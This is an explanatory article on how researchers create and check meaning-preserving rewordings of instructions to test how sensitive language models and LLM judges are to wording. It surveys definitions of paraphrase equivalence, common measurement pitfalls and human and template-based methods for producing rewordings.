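# Generating and validating semantically equivalent paraphrases of instructions for robustness experiments

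## Why do experiments reword instructions, and what must hold for them to work?

A large language model is a program that receives text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. People tell it what to do by writing an instruction, such as "judge whether this statement is true" or "summarise this passage". Any instruction can be worded in many ways, and a common experiment measures how much the wording matters. Researchers reword one instruction in several ways, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, run the model on every version and compare the responses. If the responses change although the request stayed the same, the model is reacting to the wording as well as the meaning.

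One reason to reword instructions is to check whether test scores depend on the wording. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, usually has only one wording per task, so a score may partly reflect that wording. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues studied this in *State of What Art?* (2024), using 20 models, 39 tasks, and about 5,000 reworded instructions and 6.5 million test instances. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

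Researchers also use language models as judges, to grade what other models write. A judge whose verdicts change with the wording of its instructions is "partly measuring the phrasing", as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) put it in *JudgeSense*. Phrasing can affect ordinary users too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that a model which favours certain phrasings may serve people worse because of their dialect or their command of the language. Sometimes researchers reword questions to check another finding. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measures how often models attend to a living creature before an object, for instance to a dog in a waterproof coat before an unframed watercolour when both are out in the rain. A repeat of the test with 262 reworded questions found no statistically reliable shift in four models, which is some evidence that the result does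 not depend on one phrasing.

Testing language models with paraphrases is older than chatbots. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave models sentences with a blank at the end, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and counted how often two patterns produced the same answer. They had 328 patterns for 38 relations, and the best model gave the same answer for 61.1% of pattern pairs. Those models only filled in blanks, but by 2023 instruction-following models were common and researchers had begun to reword the instructions themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) measured how much a model's performance varies across different instructions, and Mizrahi and colleagues followed in 2024 with a much larger collection. Both Elazar's group and Mizrahi's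 had people check the rewordings. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 made that check more elaborate, for example by giving a model the scoring code to consult when it vets each rewording, or by having annotators rate whether two prompts set the same task.

### The parts of the experiment

JudgeSense pairs the instruction "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each is an *instruction template*, the fixed wording of a task with a slot where the researcher inserts each statement in turn. The statement is the *input item*. Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted the same statement, byte for byte, into both templates, so that only the instruction differed.

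A *paraphrase* is a rewording intended to preserve the original meaning, though it may not do so. Two instructions are *equivalent* if the same responses would satisfy both for every input in the experiment. *Meaning drift* occurs when a paraphrase adds or drops a requirement.

*Wording sensitivity* is a change in a model's response that comes from the wording alone, when the meaning stays the same. *Decoding noise* is the variation in a model's responses when the identical prompt is run again. Models usually choose each next word partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, small differences in hardware arithmetic can change which word is chosen when the top options are nearly tied. *Task shift* is the more drastic case in which the model performs a different task after the rewording, such as answering a question it was supposed to translate.

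Switching tasks after a rewording is an error only if the new wording still describes the original task. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) tests models that edit images on request, for instance by putting a red dot wherever two black lines cross. After a paraphrase with the same meaning, 36 of 44 outputs still carried out the original task. When a keyword was swapped so that the instruction described a different task, 20 of 44 outputs followed the changed instruction and 12 still carried out the original task. An experiment that counted only changes in the task performed would score those 12 as stable, even though they didn't follow the instruction.

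### From a changed response to a claim about the model

A researcher who reports wording sensitivity is relying on four premises:

1. The two wordings are equivalent.
2. The model's responses to them differ.
3. The difference is larger than decoding noise.
4. The difference lies in the responses and not in the scoring.

From these it follows that the model depends on wording. Take any one away and it doesn't.

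Showing that responses differ is the easy part, though it matters what one compares. Mizrahi and colleagues compare accuracy and rankings. JudgeSense compares verdicts item by item, with an agreement rate

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(r_i, r'_i)$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the responses to item $i$ under the two wordings, and $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The two approaches can disagree. A judge that flips ten verdicts from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right keeps exactly the same accuracy, while $A$ falls.

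Random variation between runs can be as large as the effect of rewording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade texts under five wordings of each judging instruction, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, near zero. Agreement across wordings averaged 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Five runs of an identical prompt gave 0.89, so most of the disagreement across wordings was not noise. At a temperature of 0.7, however, the identical prompt gave only 0.39. Researchers working at that temperature could mistake noise for an effect of rewording if they didn't also repeat the identical prompt.

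The scoring method can also make accuracy appear to vary with wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the model Gemma-2 on science questions using 12 prompt templates. Under a rigid automatic scoring rule, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

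Repeat runs and better scoring can deal with both of these, but neither helps if the wordings are not equivalent, because the model's responses then differ reliably and for a good reason. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge that answers both instructions correctly is then scored as unstable. They learned this from an earlier version of JudgeSense, which they withdrew. One of its templates asked whether a response had factual errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO. If that template is paired with one asking whether the response is accurate, a perfect judge gives opposite answers on every item, so every $\delta$ is 0 and $A$ is 0, the worst possible score, while a program that always printed YES would score 1.

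This problem also arises outside work on judges. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) argues that when medical questions are reworded without a check on meaning, an experimenter cannot tell whether a changed answer shows instability or is a legitimate response to a different question.

Some changes in meaning are harder to spot than a reversed YES and NO. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies, which are models that turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. One language model wrote the paraphrases and another checked them for equivalence. One author then read the 240 paraphrases in the evaluation and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. This figure is rough because it comes from a single reader who knew the hypotheses. The problem did not overturn the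 paper's result, since the losses from rewording on the pairs the reader accepted stayed within the original margins of error, but the researchers could only learn this by checking the paraphrases.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as the same request. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do chores in a simulated household. Its paraphrases of "put a book in sidetable" include "is the book in the sidetable yet?" and "the sidetable is currently missing a book". Both can be understood as requests to fetch the book, but an agent that took the question literally would answer "no" and leave the book where it was, and it's hard to call that wrong. Among the rewordings of the action, questions and hints like these reduced the agents' success the most. How much of that drop counts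 as sensitivity to wording depends on how strictly one defines equivalence.

### A constructed example

The following example is constructed, and no model produced the responses. The input item is a short passage: "The river rose 3 metres on Monday night. The council opened the school as a shelter, and 40 families moved in." The original instruction is to summarise the passage in one sentence without numbers. The scoring rule checks that the response is one sentence long and contains no numbers.

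| Instruction | Response | Does it satisfy the instruction given? | Score under the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Summarise the passage in one sentence without giving any numbers." | "Families moved into the school after the river rose." | Yes | Pass |
| Faithful rewording: "Write a one-sentence summary of the passage that contains no numbers." | "A rising river sent families to a shelter in the school." | Yes | Pass |
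| Rewording that drops a constraint: "Sum up the passage in a single clear sentence." | "After the river rose 3 metres, 40 families moved into the school." | Yes | Fail |

The model followed the instruction it was given every time. The faithful rewording changed its sentence but not its score, so a researcher who compares scores will record no sensitivity to wording. (One who required identical text would record some, but that is a problem with the scoring.) The rewording that dropped "without giving any numbers" changed the score from pass to fail, so the researcher will wrongly record that the model fails when the request is rephrased. A quick review might miss the omission because the rewording reads well.

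A careless model that ignores the ban on numbers and always includes them would look better, because it fails under both the original and the defective rewording and its score never changes. The drift also depends on the item. If a passage contains no figures, a model would have little reason to add any, and the defective rewording would probably go unnoticed.

A researcher who changes a requirement on purpose can avoid the false verdict by changing the scoring rule to match. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. One of their prompts is for a blog post of "at least 400 words". Their rephrasing keeps that limit and the same word-counting code. For a separate variant with a limit of "around 450 words", they change the code to match. They then test whether a model passes all ten variants of a prompt. This is a fair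 test of competence across similar requests, but because some variants alter constraints or add distractions, a failure does not necessarily show sensitivity to wording.

### Rewording the instruction or rewording the input

Many studies leave the template alone and reword the input item, or reword both at once. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a task-level instruction from a case-level input. In their example, the instruction tells the model to act as a customer service representative for someone with website trouble, and the input says that the customer has been unable to sign in for four days. They note that real users rarely separate the two and would put all of this in one sentence, so they reworded whole queries, ten times each. Llama-2-70b-chat's average win rate against GPT-4 was 54.86% with the best wording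 of each query and 9.38% with the worst. Wherever there is decoding noise, picking the best and worst of eleven runs widens the gap by itself, so not all of the difference is due to wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) alter benchmark questions in *Brittlebench* and consider the meaning preserved if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. That criterion suits an input item, but a template has no correct answer until an item fills its slot.

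Rewording a task's input can make it no longer fit the question, even when its meaning stays the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewords the answer options of multiple-choice questions. One question asked which two terms describe weather, and the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" was paraphrased as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected because the paraphrase described the two things instead of giving terms for them.

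This distinction affects how to interpret the results of Kim and colleagues, who found that the household agents' success rates fell by 21 to 52% across all their paraphrases, relative to the original instructions. Those instructions came from templates with slots for an object and a place, and most of the loss came from new words in the slots, such as "novel" for "book" or "end table" for "sidetable". Agents tuned to the task with reinforcement learning kept high success rates under most rewordings of the action, so their losses largely reflect new names for objects and places, much more than changes in how the command was phrased.

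Sharing templates across items also leaves fewer paraphrases to check. The 880 items in JudgeSense use only forty pairs of templates, which a reader could go through in an afternoon. Alkaeed and colleagues reworded each of 200 medical questions ten times, which left them 2,000 candidates to verify one by one. However, a mistake in a shared template affects more items. A bad paraphrase of one question spoils one comparison, whereas a bad pair of templates in JudgeSense would spoil every item that used it, 13 to 25 depending on the task, and could push all their results in the same direction.

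## When do two instructions ask for the same thing?

Researchers disagree on how to define a paraphrase. Some compare the meanings of two sentences and others compare the correct answers to two questions, and the choice determines which rewordings an experiment may use. Most definitions come from work on statements or test questions, so they need some adapting to fit instructions.

### Comparing meanings

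Under the loosest definition, from *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013), two sentences are paraphrases if they convey approximately the same meaning in different words. Bhagat and Hovy call these "quasi-paraphrases" because a logician would insist on exactly the same meaning. They sort the possible changes into 25 classes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, turning an active verb passive, or exchanging one small grammatical word for another. One class allows roughly equivalent numbers, so "at least 23" soldiers may become "about 25".

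Bhagat and Hovy's two annotators accepted 95% of changes to numbers as paraphrases. That tolerance may suit a news report, but it is too loose for an instruction, since a 900-word blog post satisfies "at least 400 words" and badly misses "around 450 words". The annotators also accepted 80% of changes to verbs like "must" and "may", which in an instruction could turn "you must cite a source" into "you may cite a source".

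The percentages are rough, since each rests on ten sentence pairs and two annotators, who agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Bhagat and Hovy say that replacing a name with a pronoun often preserves meaning most strictly, and that changing the tense may preserve it less well than many other changes, but the annotators accepted 70% of the pairs for each. A typology like this can help describe what a rewording changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the change matters in a particular sentence.

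*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) objects that Bhagat and Hovy's definition leaves "meaning" undefined, and argues that paraphrases must be equivalent as whole sentences. Comparing single words is not enough, because whether one can replace another depends on the sentence. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives the example of "financial institute", which can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about tying up a boat.

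Entailment gives a stricter definition. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two statements are equivalent if each entails the other. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse holds only for a listener who knows that the speaker's dog is a chihuahua. Wahle regards the two as approximately equivalent in many settings, because "my" makes it easy to tell which animal the speaker means. He adds that "chihuahuas" and "dogs" aren't interchangeable when describing someone who dislikes chihuahuas, since that person may be fond of dogs in general. Similarly, "Count the dogs in this photo" and "Count the chihuahuas in this photo" have the same answer only for some photos.

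### Comparing answers and scores

Researchers who test models on questions with known answers can treat two wordings as equivalent if they have the same correct answer, even if their meanings differ. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger do this in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, using a task in which a model decides whether new information makes a guess about a situation more or less likely. In one example, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, the guess is that he is smiling, and the new information is "The man got a discount." They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording. The original mentions neither a coupon nor a percentage, but both versions make the smile more likely.

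They call this a *label-preserving* paraphrase. It must keep the correct label, not contradict the context, and stay consistent with the situation the original describes. The last two conditions are needed because the task has only two labels. For example, "The man won the lottery" would also make the smile more likely, but would be a different problem.

Romanou and colleagues require an altered benchmark question to keep the same correct answer and all necessary information. This doesn't rule out adding material, and their alterations include personas, emotional phrases and typos. These usually don't change which option is right in a multiple-choice test, but adding a persona to an instruction to write a short story could easily change which stories are suitable.

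When a program does the scoring, a researcher can also call two wordings equivalent if the same program is right for both. This is convenient, but its reliability depends on the program. Code that only counts words works equally well for a 400-word post about cats and one about dogs, even though the requests differ. A program can also be too strict. Mizrahi and colleagues scored their BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which rejects a correct answer if it appears inside a full sentence. They also traced an odd result on another benchmark mostly to an error in its evaluation script.

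These definitions don't form a single scale from loose to strict. The coupon sentence keeps the label but fails mutual entailment. The earlier multiple-choice option about wind and erosion kept its meaning when reworded but no longer fitted a question that asked for terms.

### Why entailment needs adapting

Entailment depends on truth, and an instruction is neither true nor false. Charlow's *The Meaning of Imperatives* illustrates this with the command "Eat your vegetables!", to which "That's false" is not a sensible reply. Some theorists have still tried to give truth conditions to imperatives (sentences in the form of a command). One proposal treats "Eat your vegetables!" as short for "I command that you eat your vegetables". Charlow rejects it because people also use imperatives to invite, advise and permit, as in "Have a piece of fruit".

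Another proposal is that "eat your vegetables" means roughly "you must eat your vegetables". Charlow thinks this explains much more, including why "Shut the door, although you may leave it open" sounds contradictory. But he argues that the same style of reasoning would also show that the question "Did Bobby eat his vegetables?" means "Bobby might have eaten his vegetables", which hardly any semanticist believes.

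Even if the "must" proposal is wrong as a theory of meaning, experimenters can use it as a practical test by restating each instruction as a claim about the response and checking whether the claims entail each other. "The response must be one sentence without numbers" entails "the response must be one sentence", but the second does not entail the first, so the two instructions are not equivalent.

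Other theorists start from what it takes to carry out an imperative. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, identifies an imperative's content with "realization conditions". Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, defines its meaning by the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. In the third part of that work, Fine extends the account to conditional imperatives such as "take an umbrella if it rains". Plans comply with these imperatives, where a plan is a function that assigns actions to circumstances. He imagines a robot that receives information in statements and instructions in imperatives, and has to work out what to do.

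An instruction template resembles a conditional imperative, since what counts as carrying it out depends on the input item in the slot. Many templates are questions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?", and the same approach works for them. Charlow notes that the standard view in semantics ties a question's meaning to a set of answers. Which of those answers are correct depends on the input item.

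### Comparing satisfying responses

Let $A(i,x)$ be the set of responses that satisfy instruction $i$ on input $x$. The notation does not come from the literature on imperatives, though Fine's plans are close to it. In this notation, the earlier definition makes instructions $i$ and $j$ equivalent over a set of inputs $X$ if

$$A(i,x) = A(j,x)\quad\text{for every } x \in X.$$

If $A(i,x)$ is a subset of $A(j,x)$ for every input $x$, and is smaller for at least one, then $i$ is stricter than $j$. This corresponds to one-way entailment, because any response that satisfies $i$ also satisfies $j$. The sets can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, a 420-word post could satisfy both "at least 400 words" and "around 450 words", but a 900-word post satisfies only the first, and a 399-word post might satisfy only the second.

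If only one label satisfies the instruction for each input, two instructions are equivalent in this sense exactly when they have the same correct label on every input. The definition is more demanding when many responses would do, as with summaries or stories. It also covers the form of the answer. For example, "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" rules out "No, because the date is wrong", but that response arguably becomes acceptable if a rewording drops "only".

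Which wording is stricter also matters when a researcher scores every response by the original instruction's rule. A model can follow a looser rewording and still fail, as in the constructed example, where the rewording omitted the ban on numbers. If the rewording is stricter, every response that follows it passes, so the model may score higher than it did under the original. For example, adding "answer with one word" to a question could raise a score that depends on exact string matching.

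Fine's own notion of equivalence is more fine-grained than a comparison of sets. "It rains" is logically equivalent to "it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind". But a person might sensibly say "take an umbrella if it rains" without wanting anyone to take one in a strong wind. Under one of Fine's rules, "if A or B, do C" amounts to "if A, do C, and if B, do C". Substituting the longer condition would therefore add an order to take an umbrella when it rains and there is a strong wind, so Fine does not allow such substitutions. A paraphrase that spells out a case can thus remove an exception that a sensible reader would have made.

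### Testing the definition on small edits

Mizrahi and colleagues list pairs of templates that differ by a word or a punctuation mark but produce very different accuracies. They call their paraphrases semantically equivalent, although the annotator checked them for coherence and relevance to the task, which is a looser test than requiring that exactly the same responses satisfy both instructions. The pairs below come from LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple tasks with words and letters, and the models are all from 2023 or earlier.

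| Edit | Reported accuracy, before and after | Does the satisfying set change? |
|---|---|---|
| "Create a *word* that excludes the letter ..." to "Create a *term* ..." | text-davinci-002: 0.54 to 0.04; text-davinci-003: 0.96 to 0.58; GPT-3.5-Turbo: 0.81 to 0.42 | Probably, since a term can have several words |
| "What is *the* word that rhymes with ..." to "What is *a* word ...", followed by two options | text-davinci-002: 0.03 to 0.78 | Not if exactly one option rhymes |
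| "write a word without the letter ..." to "without *using* the letter ..." | Flan-T5-large: 0.46 to 0.12; Falcon-7B: 0.12 to 0.35 | Only for responses that contain more than the word |
| "and" to "or" | Average change of +0.23 for Flan-T5-small, +0.13 for Flan-T5-base and +0.10 for Flan-T5-large; at most 0.04 either way for 13 other models | Depends on the rest of the sentence |
| Comma to colon before the two options in "Which word is a rhyme for ..." | text-davinci-002: 0.08 to 0.85; text-davinci-003: 0.48 to 0.90 | Yes, on one reading |
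| Quotation marks added to the words in "Compare the length of ... and .... Which one is longer?" | GPT-3.5-Turbo: 0.04 to 0.70 | Yes, on one reading |
| Quotation marks added to the words in "Which word has a greater number of letters ..." | text-davinci-003: 0.60 to 0.14 | No |

Changing "word" to "term" probably enlarges the set of acceptable responses. "Solar wind" is a term without the letter "e", but it isn't a word. Because people coin terms, a model asked to "create" one might also reasonably invent it. A script that expects a single existing word would mark both responses wrong. The accuracies alone don't show how many of the new failures were responses like these, so the drop is weak evidence of wording sensitivity.

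The change from "the" to "a" is better evidence. "The word that rhymes" implies that exactly one word does. If only one of the two options rhymes, both wordings have the same correct answer. If both rhyme, "a word" allows either, while "the word" rests on a false assumption. Even if only one rhymes, the score of 0.03 is strange, because guessing would give about 0.5. Either text-davinci-002 chose the wrong word almost every time or, more plausibly, it gave responses that the script did not accept. Someone would have to read the responses to tell whether the rhyming or the form of the answer was at fault.

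"Without the letter" and "without using the letter" allow the same one-word responses. The two instructions could differ if a model adds other words. If the letter is "e", for example, "Here is a word: cat" gives a suitable word but uses the letter elsewhere. A difference in meaning poorly explains the results, however, because Flan-T5-large lost accuracy and Falcon-7B gained it. The accuracies on these letter tasks are all multiples of 1/26 to within rounding, which suggests one trial per letter of the alphabet. If so, the fall from 0.46 to 0.12 is a fall from 12 letters to 3, and each letter changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

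Whether changing "and" to "or" preserves an instruction's meaning depends on the template. "Of the words 'cat' and 'horse', which is longer?" means the same thing with "or", but "Write a sentence containing 'cat' and 'horse'" does not, because a sentence containing only 'cat' would then be enough.

Even a punctuation edit can change the request. With words inserted and a comma before the options, the rhyming template becomes 'Which word is a rhyme for "cat", "hat" or "dog"?' A reader may look for a word that rhymes with any of the three, in which case "bat" is a good answer. A colon before the options removes that reading, so part of the gain of 0.77 for text-davinci-002 may come from a clearer question.

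Quotation marks have a similar effect in the question about length. "Compare the length of whale and caterpillar. Which one is longer?" could be about animals, in which case the answer is the whale. Putting quotation marks around the two words makes the question about spelling, and the answer becomes "caterpillar". The template that asks which word has more letters is already clearly about spelling, so adding quotation marks does not change its satisfying set. Accuracy still fell, by 0.46 for text-davinci-003, 0.31 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.27 for text-davinci-002. This template therefore gives much cleaner evidence of sensitivity to form than the question about length, even though the edit is the same. Classifying edits by type, as "added quotation marks" or "replaced a synonym", would miss this difference.

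### What the wording leaves unstated

Using the definition means deciding what belongs in $A(i,x)$, but instructions leave a good deal unstated, often including the form of the answer. "Which of these is longer?" suggests a one-word answer, while "Compare these and tell me which is longer" suggests a sentence or two of comparison. A person would accept either response to either wording, but a program that looks for one word would reject the longer one. The researcher has to decide whether brevity is part of the request and, if it is, state it in both versions.

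Instructions can also differ in what they presuppose. Wahle offers "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as a pair with no words in common and the same meaning. They are close in meaning, but "stop" assumes that the listener already procrastinates. Similarly, "Correct the error in this sentence" and "Correct any errors in this sentence" ask for the same thing when the sentence has exactly one error. If it has none, a model can satisfy the second instruction by returning the sentence unchanged, but it cannot satisfy the first. A model that invents an error to correct has responded badly, but the wording made that response more likely.

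Bhagat and Hovy deliberately ignore connotation. They accept "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, although "cram in" suggests disapproval. Connotation could matter more in an instruction. Changing "List the points the author makes" to "List the points the author harps on" narrows the request to repeated points and hints that they are tiresome. It is harder to decide whether wordings that differ in register, or level of formality, are equivalent. A request for "a synopsis of the enclosed document" and a request to "sum this up for me" have the same explicit content, but a reader might reasonably answer the first more formally. If the experiment measures tone, the two wordings invite different answers, but experimenters can ignore the difference in register if they are measuring whether the summary is accurate.

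The wording of a judging or rating task sets an unstated threshold. A summary with one trivial slip could deserve a yes to "Is this summary accurate?", but it deserves a no to "Is this summary completely accurate?" Both questions have the same answer for flawless summaries and for hopeless ones, so a reviewer who tries only a few clear cases will miss the difference. Similarly, a good but imperfect essay might earn 5 on a scale from "poor" to "excellent" and only 4 on one from "unacceptable" to "perfect". A judge model that changes its grade between those scales may have understood both correctly.

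A satisfying set also either includes a response or excludes it, but responses can follow many instructions to varying degrees. For example, no line separates the responses that satisfy "write a clear explanation" from those that don't. Researchers can set a minimum standard and compare the responses that meet it, but the same responses might meet the minimum under two wordings even though the best response is different for each.

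### Equivalent for which inputs, and for what purpose?

Because the definition refers to a set of inputs, two instructions can be equivalent in one experiment and not in another. "Correct the error" and "correct any errors" are interchangeable if the researcher has planted one error in every sentence, but not if the dataset also includes error-free sentences as a control. Researchers should therefore review a paraphrase again before using it with a different dataset.

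A narrow set of inputs can also make the definition too loose. If every list in a test is in ascending order, "give the largest number" and "give the last number" have the same satisfying responses. They still aren't paraphrases, and a gap between a model's scores on them would not show sensitivity to wording. Comparing the two instructions on inputs that the template allows but the dataset lacks, such as an unsorted list, helps guard against this mistake.

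A study's purpose can justify a looser or stricter standard. Srikanth and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would still get credit if the person who wrote a test question had phrased it differently. Writers vary small details, so the coupon is acceptable. Romanou and colleagues wanted to include messy input like that of real users, so typos are acceptable, even though adding a typo is hardly paraphrasing. Bhagat and Hovy expected the usefulness of a paraphrase to depend on the application.

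Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) needed a stricter standard in *SPARTA*. They tested models that mark the part of an image described by a text query, and searched for rewordings that keep the query's meaning but make the model fail. They found "alternative expressions of the same meaning" too broad a definition to check automatically. They also required rewordings to keep the query's capitalisation and final punctuation, because some queries are full sentences and others are fragments.

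They also rejected rewordings that read like riddles. One replaces "the sauce" with a description of a somewhat fluid component spread over the plate that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. They object that this could also describe oil or dressing. If a photo shows a plate with sauce and nothing else that fits the description, the riddle and the original pick out the same region, so their satisfying sets are equal. The riddle would still be a poor test of ordinary rephrasing, because a model may fail it only by not solving a puzzle that no user would set.

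Another riddle in the same study replaces "the youngest person" with the individual who would stand nearest the front if everyone in the image lined up in order of birth. Zinkovich and colleagues cite it as indirect and wordy, but a worse fault is that it describes the oldest person, who was born first.

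## How do people, template banks and back-translation supply rewordings?

The most direct way to get a rewording is to ask a person to write one. The wording depends on how much of the task the person sees and what the researcher tells them to keep. Two large collections of human wordings, one of instructions and one of test problems, came from very different requests, which affects what researchers can conclude from each.

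### Human writers

Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models trained on many tasks phrased as instructions do well only with phrasings like those in their training data. They collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing. The tasks came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from BIG-bench. Each volunteer received a description of each task, its input and output format and an example. They had about half an hour for 10 to 15 tasks, or two to three minutes per task.

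In one test question, a model had to choose whether liquids in deserts, which are extremely dry, will be "rainbow", "plentiful", "meager" or "talented". It chose "meager" when given an instruction from its training data, but "rainbow" when given a new instruction to select the correct answer "after carefully examining each answer". The table shows average accuracy over all the tasks, in per cent.

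| Model | Instructions from training | New instructions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |

These drops average 3.8 points. The paper's text gives an average of over five, which doesn't match its results. The drop for T0++ was not statistically significant. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, but Alpaca-7B lost 15.7 on BIG-bench tasks that sort texts into several categories. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

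The drop is a reasonable estimate of what happened when another competent person wrote the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about wording alone, because Sun and colleagues did not ask for paraphrases. They asked each student for the instruction that the student thought would "work the best". Students could tell the model to return either the letter of an option or its full text, and they could leave out any part of the input that they considered a distraction. Two instructions that require different forms of answer are not equivalent under the definition in the previous section. The instructions from training were also general and reused for every task of the same type, while the students wrote theirs for a particular BIG-bench task. The two sets of instructions therefore differed in familiarity, generality and sometimes the requested output, as well as in wording.

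In a follow-up experiment meant to show how much familiarity matters, Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B instructions that it had seen in training but that belonged to a different task with the same output format. On average, these did better than correct instructions it had not seen. However, the detailed results for the 3-billion-parameter version suggest a weaker effect. The wrong instructions scored 52.2, the students' instructions 55.3 and the benchmark designers' 44.2, so in that model the wrong instructions beat the correct ones overall only when the students' and designers' scores are averaged.

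Srikanth and colleagues gave their writers a much narrower task. They built the ParaNLU dataset from 1,000 reasoning problems, half easy and half hard, and recruited native English speakers on a crowdsourcing site at about $12 an hour. For each problem, three workers each wrote three rewordings of the target sentence. They saw the whole problem, presented as a short story or scenario to hide the underlying test, and had to follow the label-preserving definition described earlier. As they typed, the page showed how many words their version shared with the original, to encourage them to change the wording.

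One of the authors then read every submission. For the sentence "You are too lazy to get out of bed", the dataset includes "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed". It excludes a version in which the person feels sick, since illness is a different reason for staying in bed. In another problem, two men adjust the wheels of their skateboards as they walk, and the author rejected a version in which they re-wax the boards. A second author and two outsiders judged a sample of 100 submissions, and agreement among the four readers was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81). The final dataset has 7,782 human paraphrases. If every worker submitted all three rewordings, there were 9,000 candidates, so roughly one in seven failed the check. People also change meanings, even when they have the context and a written definition to follow.

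Srikanth and colleagues also used a trained paraphrase model and a version of GPT-3 to produce 7,295 valid paraphrases, which they put through the same check. They then measured how much each set differed from the original sentences. In the table below, higher values mean greater difference for measures of wording and sentence structure, but greater similarity for measures of meaning.

| Source of the problems | Difference in words, people / models | Difference in structure, people / models | Similarity in meaning, people / models |
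|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 35.3 / 25.0 | 26.8 / 20.3 | 64.0 / 74.3 |
| Described scenes | 34.4 / 24.1 | 24.6 / 18.5 | 67.4 / 76.3 |
| Everyday events | 36.9 / 30.4 | 22.4 / 19.2 | 58.7 / 66.7 |
| Social norms | 40.0 / 30.8 | 24.5 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 70.1 |

Human paraphrases varied more in both words and structure than machine paraphrases in all four groups. A model that Srikanth and colleagues had trained on these tasks was more consistent on the machine paraphrases in every group except social norms, so testing it only on those would have made it look more stable than it was on human ones.

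The comparison is not quite even, though. The workers saw the whole problem and a running measure of overlap, while the two generators, both from 2022, were given only the sentence to be reworded. The human versions were also less similar in meaning, partly because the workers could add small details. In one story a man "placed" his new television where he wanted it, and an accepted rewording has him mounting it on the wall. Some of the extra inconsistency may therefore come from added content. In instructions, an added detail can become an added requirement, so greater variety is only an advantage if somebody checks what else has changed.

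### Template banks

People can't write and read several rewordings of every item in a very large benchmark. Researchers can instead write a *template bank*, a fixed set of templates that they reuse across items. The instructions from training that Sun and colleagues used work this way, since one general wording can serve any number of multiple-choice questions.

ParaRel, built by Elazar and colleagues, is a good example of a carefully constructed bank. Its patterns express relations between two things, such as a person and a birthplace. The team began with one existing pattern for each relation and added paraphrases from an older, automatically generated collection, leaving out the incorrect ones. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both members of a known pair and extracted more patterns from them by hand. Finally, the annotators added patterns of their own. Two more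 experts reviewed the whole set, discussed disagreements and discarded any pattern they could not agree on. Each relation ended up with 2 to 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63.

To check the result, Elazar and colleagues filled the patterns with random pairs and asked graduate students whether the sentences were paraphrases. The students' answers matched the intended label for 95.5% of 156 candidate paraphrases and 98.3% of 61 planted errors, which were patterns from a different relation. These figures are a little generous, because students who disagreed with the intended label got a second chance to answer, and because a pattern about somebody's employer is easy to tell from one about their birthplace. The planted errors show that the students were paying attention, but not that they would have noticed a subtle change.

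Because items share templates, each pair of templates needs to be checked only once. In ParaRel, comparing each pattern with the original one for its relation takes about 290 checks. If each of its 26,813 facts had its own set of rewordings, it would take around 200,000.

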